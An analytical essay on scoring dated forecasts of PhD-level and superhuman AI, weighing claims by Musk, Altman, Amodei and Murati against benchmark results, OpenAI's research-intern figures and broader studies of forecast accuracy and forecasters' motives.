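Testing a new scientific theory can take years, but anyone can score a dated forecast as soon as its date passes, provided the criteria for success were set beforehand. By December 2026, several forecasts of PhD-level and Einstein-level AI had reached their deadlines, and others had little more than a year left.

### How to score a forecast

The scorer should write down the criteria before scoring a forecast. Most forecasts need a strict criterion, which takes the speaker's words at face value, and a loose one, which is the least that a fair listener could have taken them to mean. Scoring the forecast separately against each avoids an argument about what the speaker meant.

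Someone other than the forecaster should judge whether a forecast was met. The judge needs a third verdict besides "met" and "missed", for forecasts that could never have failed. Counting these as met would reward vagueness, and omitting them would hide how often a forecaster makes them.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, followed most of these rules when they made a bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of that year. Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer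 can check. Brundage would still need two of these four if AI did all six easier tasks.

A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, which can take months. A task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so Brundage doesn't lose merely because no company tried. The two later narrowed the task about proofs after a mathematician raised concerns. Such a change is suspicious only after the deadline. Brundage risks $20,000 of charitable donations to win $2,000, which makes sense only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%.

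The table applies strict and loose readings to the main dated forecasts.

| Forecast | Deadline | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati, June 2024: PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks | December 2025 | Matches PhD holders at a research task: no adequate test | Matches them on an exam: met |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Beats everyone at every mental task: missed | Knows more subjects than any person: met |
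| Musk, July 2025: Grok discovers useful new technologies | End of 2026 | Grok does so alone: open | Researchers do so with its help: open |
| Musk, September 2025: AI surpasses the smartest human | End of 2026 | As for April 2024: almost certain to miss | As for April 2024: met |
| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | As reliable as a human intern on tasks of a few days: not shown | Does well-defined tasks while people steer: met |
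| Amodei, January 2026: models do all software developers' work | January 2027 | No work left for developers: likely to miss | Models do most of the industry's programming: open |
| Musk, August 2026: AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Beats the best people at every such task: open | Beats most professionals at most of them: open |
| Amodei, January 2026: Nobel-level research in multiple fields | January 2028 | Models do it without expert steering: open | Experts do it with models: open |
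| Altman, October 2025: a "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Chooses and completes its own projects: open | Completes projects that people choose: open |

Several other forecasts can't be shown to be wrong. Kevin Scott forecast a model that could pass a PhD qualifying exam but gave no year. Musk's remark that Grok "might" discover new physics in 2026 would be true even if it discovered nothing. Altman forecast that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, but nobody has a unit for measuring intellectual capacity.

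*2025 in AI predictions* includes Anthony Aguirre's forecast that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. This forecast can't fail, because no event could show that the time had run out. The paper also includes Kevin Roose's prediction that at least one company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, which anyone can check against what companies say. OpenAI's slogan "Welcome to the AGI era" in September 2026 satisfies a loose reading of Roose's prediction. Whether a strict reading has been met is harder to settle, because OpenAI's president said only that AGI "might be about this model".

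### Murati, Musk and Amodei

By the end of Murati's eighteen months, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored 92% on GPQA, compared with 70% for OpenAI's panel of PhD holders. That lead is almost six standard errors, and Grok 4 had already beaten the panel by 18 points in July. Murati spoke only of specific tasks, so one exam is enough to meet the loose reading of her forecast. The closest available test of the strict reading was FrontierScience's Research tier, but it has no human baseline, so GPT-5.2's score on it can't show whether the forecast was met.

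Musk made his April 2024 forecast in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because people still did far better than the best models at simple visual puzzles well into 2026. It was right if "smarter" only means having broader knowledge, because no individual could match the models' breadth on Humanity's Last Exam. But meeting that standard is hardly an achievement, since an encyclopedia also covers more subjects than any person knows.

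AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, also marks this forecast as missed. By August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. With only five cases, the true success rate could also be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

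"Probably" also makes a single miss hard to interpret. Someone who uses it to mean a 70% chance should be wrong three times in ten. A long record would show whether Musk is wrong more often than that, but he has given several overlapping dates. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged his forecast of AGI by 2029. *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (Gizchina, 2026) reported that in March 2026 he agreed with a social media post that gave it three years, which again means 2029. On 31 August he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". By late September his date was the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028, according to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026).

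Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027 without saying so. That is fair about the date, but the claim changed too. The August version is narrower because it leaves out physical work, but it covers "anything" digital, so a single digital task that people still do better would refute it. The summary in Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* softened this to "nearly all" digital work. The two versions could easily have different outcomes by the end of 2027, so a scorer should use Musk's own words.

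Amodei's Nobel forecast comes due in January 2028. The year's mathematical results are the best evidence in its favour, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and he spoke of multiple fields. The Nobel committees can't act as judges because they often wait decades before honouring a discovery. Somebody could still set a criterion now. For example, a panel of laureates might have to agree, without knowing how the work was done, that results in at least two of physics, chemistry and medicine were of prize-winning quality. Laboratories would also have to confirm the results by the deadline, which could rule out a correct theory that takes longer to test.

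### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's research intern is the clearest case of a company grading its own forecast. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that he called these aims the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. OpenAI has since described the intern as a goal with a date, so it is fair to score it as one, even though "plausible" is another word that makes a forecast almost impossible to fail.

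On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term, taken the measurements and published the verdict itself.

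The definition is reasonable, since human interns also get well-defined tasks and supervision. It specifies the task and the conditions but not how often the system must succeed. A system that "can" carry out such tasks might finish one in ten or nine in ten.

OpenAI's most quoted figure doesn't help with this. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. As late as May, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. The figure counts only running time, although it may sound like three extra researchers for each human one, as Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

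OpenAI published an update on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) give its main results. The next table sorts the figures from both reports by what they measure.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August; 5.7 per researcher in October | Use |
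| Median agent use of over $600 a day per researcher in August and $2,400 in October, at list prices | Use, which also rises when researchers switch to dearer models |
| Record number of experiments per experimenter in August | Activity, helped by more computing power |
| Fewer requests for help in an internal support channel | Ability at troubleshooting, indirectly |
| Median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents | Opinion of the agents' value, in a hypothetical choice |
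| Tasks of 2–4 hours finished without help: 23% in March, 46% in October | Ability |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours finished without help: 13% in March, 35% in October | Ability |

The success rates are the most useful figures for judging the claim, but they have weaknesses too. For the September report, an AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, and only for tasks whose outcome it could find. The times are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

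Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from a third of the jobs to two thirds, the overall success rate would rise from 43% to 61% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in ability.

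Summaries can also make the agents look worse than they are. A summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, restated the 25% as agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks. But the 25% counts only successes without human help, and some of the other tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

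The longest of these tasks take about one working day, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days. In October the success rate was 46% for tasks that typically take about three hours and 35% for those that take about six. As a rough extrapolation, if each further doubling in length lowered the rate by the same proportion, agents would finish about 20% of 24-hour tasks without help. The true figure could be well above or below that, but agents that "can carry out" such tasks don't yet usually do so unaided.

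According to the September report, people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In the November interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement, complained about "AI slop" and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, so the division of labour may be changing.

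On a loose reading, the forecast was therefore met on time, because OpenAI has a system that does well-defined research work while people steer it. Whether the system is as dependable as a human intern is still unknown, because OpenAI didn't compare the two. The nearest independent test, Lee and colleagues' trial of whole follow-up studies, gives some reason for doubt, since none of GPT-6 Astra's papers met all the scientists' conditions. A fairer test of the intern claim would use shorter projects that real interns had completed, and an outside evaluator would grade both sets of work without knowing who had done it.

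Outsiders can evaluate this kind of claim. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November, the independent evaluation group METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check that judgement themselves.

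### Eighteen months of forecasts

Judging whether people generally expect too much of AI or too little takes more than a few famous predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only ones who overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

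Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected in 2030. Epoch AI's corrections to the problems raised scores, so part of the gap may come from a change in the test. His forecast was still too low, since models had already passed 32% by the end of 2025.

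He gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. On the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can be a sign of a larger one later.

The biggest errors were about mathematical research. A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI released its model's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which Todd counts as an apparent solution. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. One way to score such a forecast is the Brier score,

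(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Todd's is 0.86, while somebody who had answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Unlike a simple hit or miss, the Brier score penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

Todd's conclusion is strongest for things that are easy to count, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI also found that the median forecasts in an earlier survey were mostly close to the results for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%.

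The Ledger judges famous predictions more harshly than Todd judges those of company leaders, but the two use different rules. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. The Ledger's rule suits a reader who has to act by a particular date, and Todd's is better for estimating how fast AI is improving. If Todd's factor of up to three also held for longer forecasts, Amodei's two-year forecast for Nobel-level research would become two to six years, ending between 2028 and 2032.

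Forecasters can hedge by giving a range, but many make it too narrow. Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer to questions about AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no answer could fall within more than half of them. People were overconfident on every question, some expecting rapid progress and others slow progress.

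### Motives and bets

Bold forecasts can help company leaders attract investors, customers and recruits, and few people will remember the date two years later. Marcus accuses Musk of repeatedly missing in a "self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction", and criticises journalists for passing on his predictions without checking his record. Marcus is right that they should check it. He may also be right about the share price, but Musk could just as well believe what he says, and his forecast for 2025 was wrong in either case.

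Sceptics have incentives as well. Marcus has published books and a newsletter that criticise the industry, and his readers expect him to find fault with it. He has made mistakes in that direction. In 2025 he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of the coming progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who got it right. Marcus also wrote in September 2026 that Altman had said GPT-5 "could do anything a PhD could". Altman had made the smaller, though still large, claim that using it was like talking to an expert.

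In the same article, Marcus estimated that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. He is a party to that bet, so his count shouldn't decide it. His estimate also looks too low for the task about translating proofs, given the hundreds of computer-checkable proofs that OpenAI's model produced in October. But the agreed test requires AI to translate the proofs in all 20 papers, and the judges haven't ruled on it.

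Losing a bet costs money, so a bet can show how much people believe their own forecasts. In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Marcus announced in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't answer. Marcus says he offered another $1 million bet on the August 2026 forecast and again heard nothing.

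Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his forecasts. A million dollars means little to him, and accepting would have given a critic publicity. He had also said only that his date was probable, so a bet at even odds might not have appealed to him. The offer is also weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, because he would lose no money if Musk ignored it, and he wrote that he, like 93% of a prediction market, expected Musk to refuse. The bet with Brundage is more informative because both men accepted it.

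A speaker's motive can make a statement worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do Nobel-level research by 2028, and believes that the head of an AI company would predict it whether or not it was likely. The prediction is then not evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Lowering it to 10% because the speaker has shares to sell would be a mistake. The same applies to a sceptic who would predict failure in any case. The reader has to look at other evidence, such as test results and the speaker's past forecasts.

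Guesses about motive can also mislead. Company leaders had the strongest financial reasons to exaggerate, yet Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, perhaps because they see new models before anyone else. A reader commenting in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* had once assumed that forecasters put AGI too early because they hoped to live to see it, but later agreed that the forecasts had been biased towards dates that were too late.
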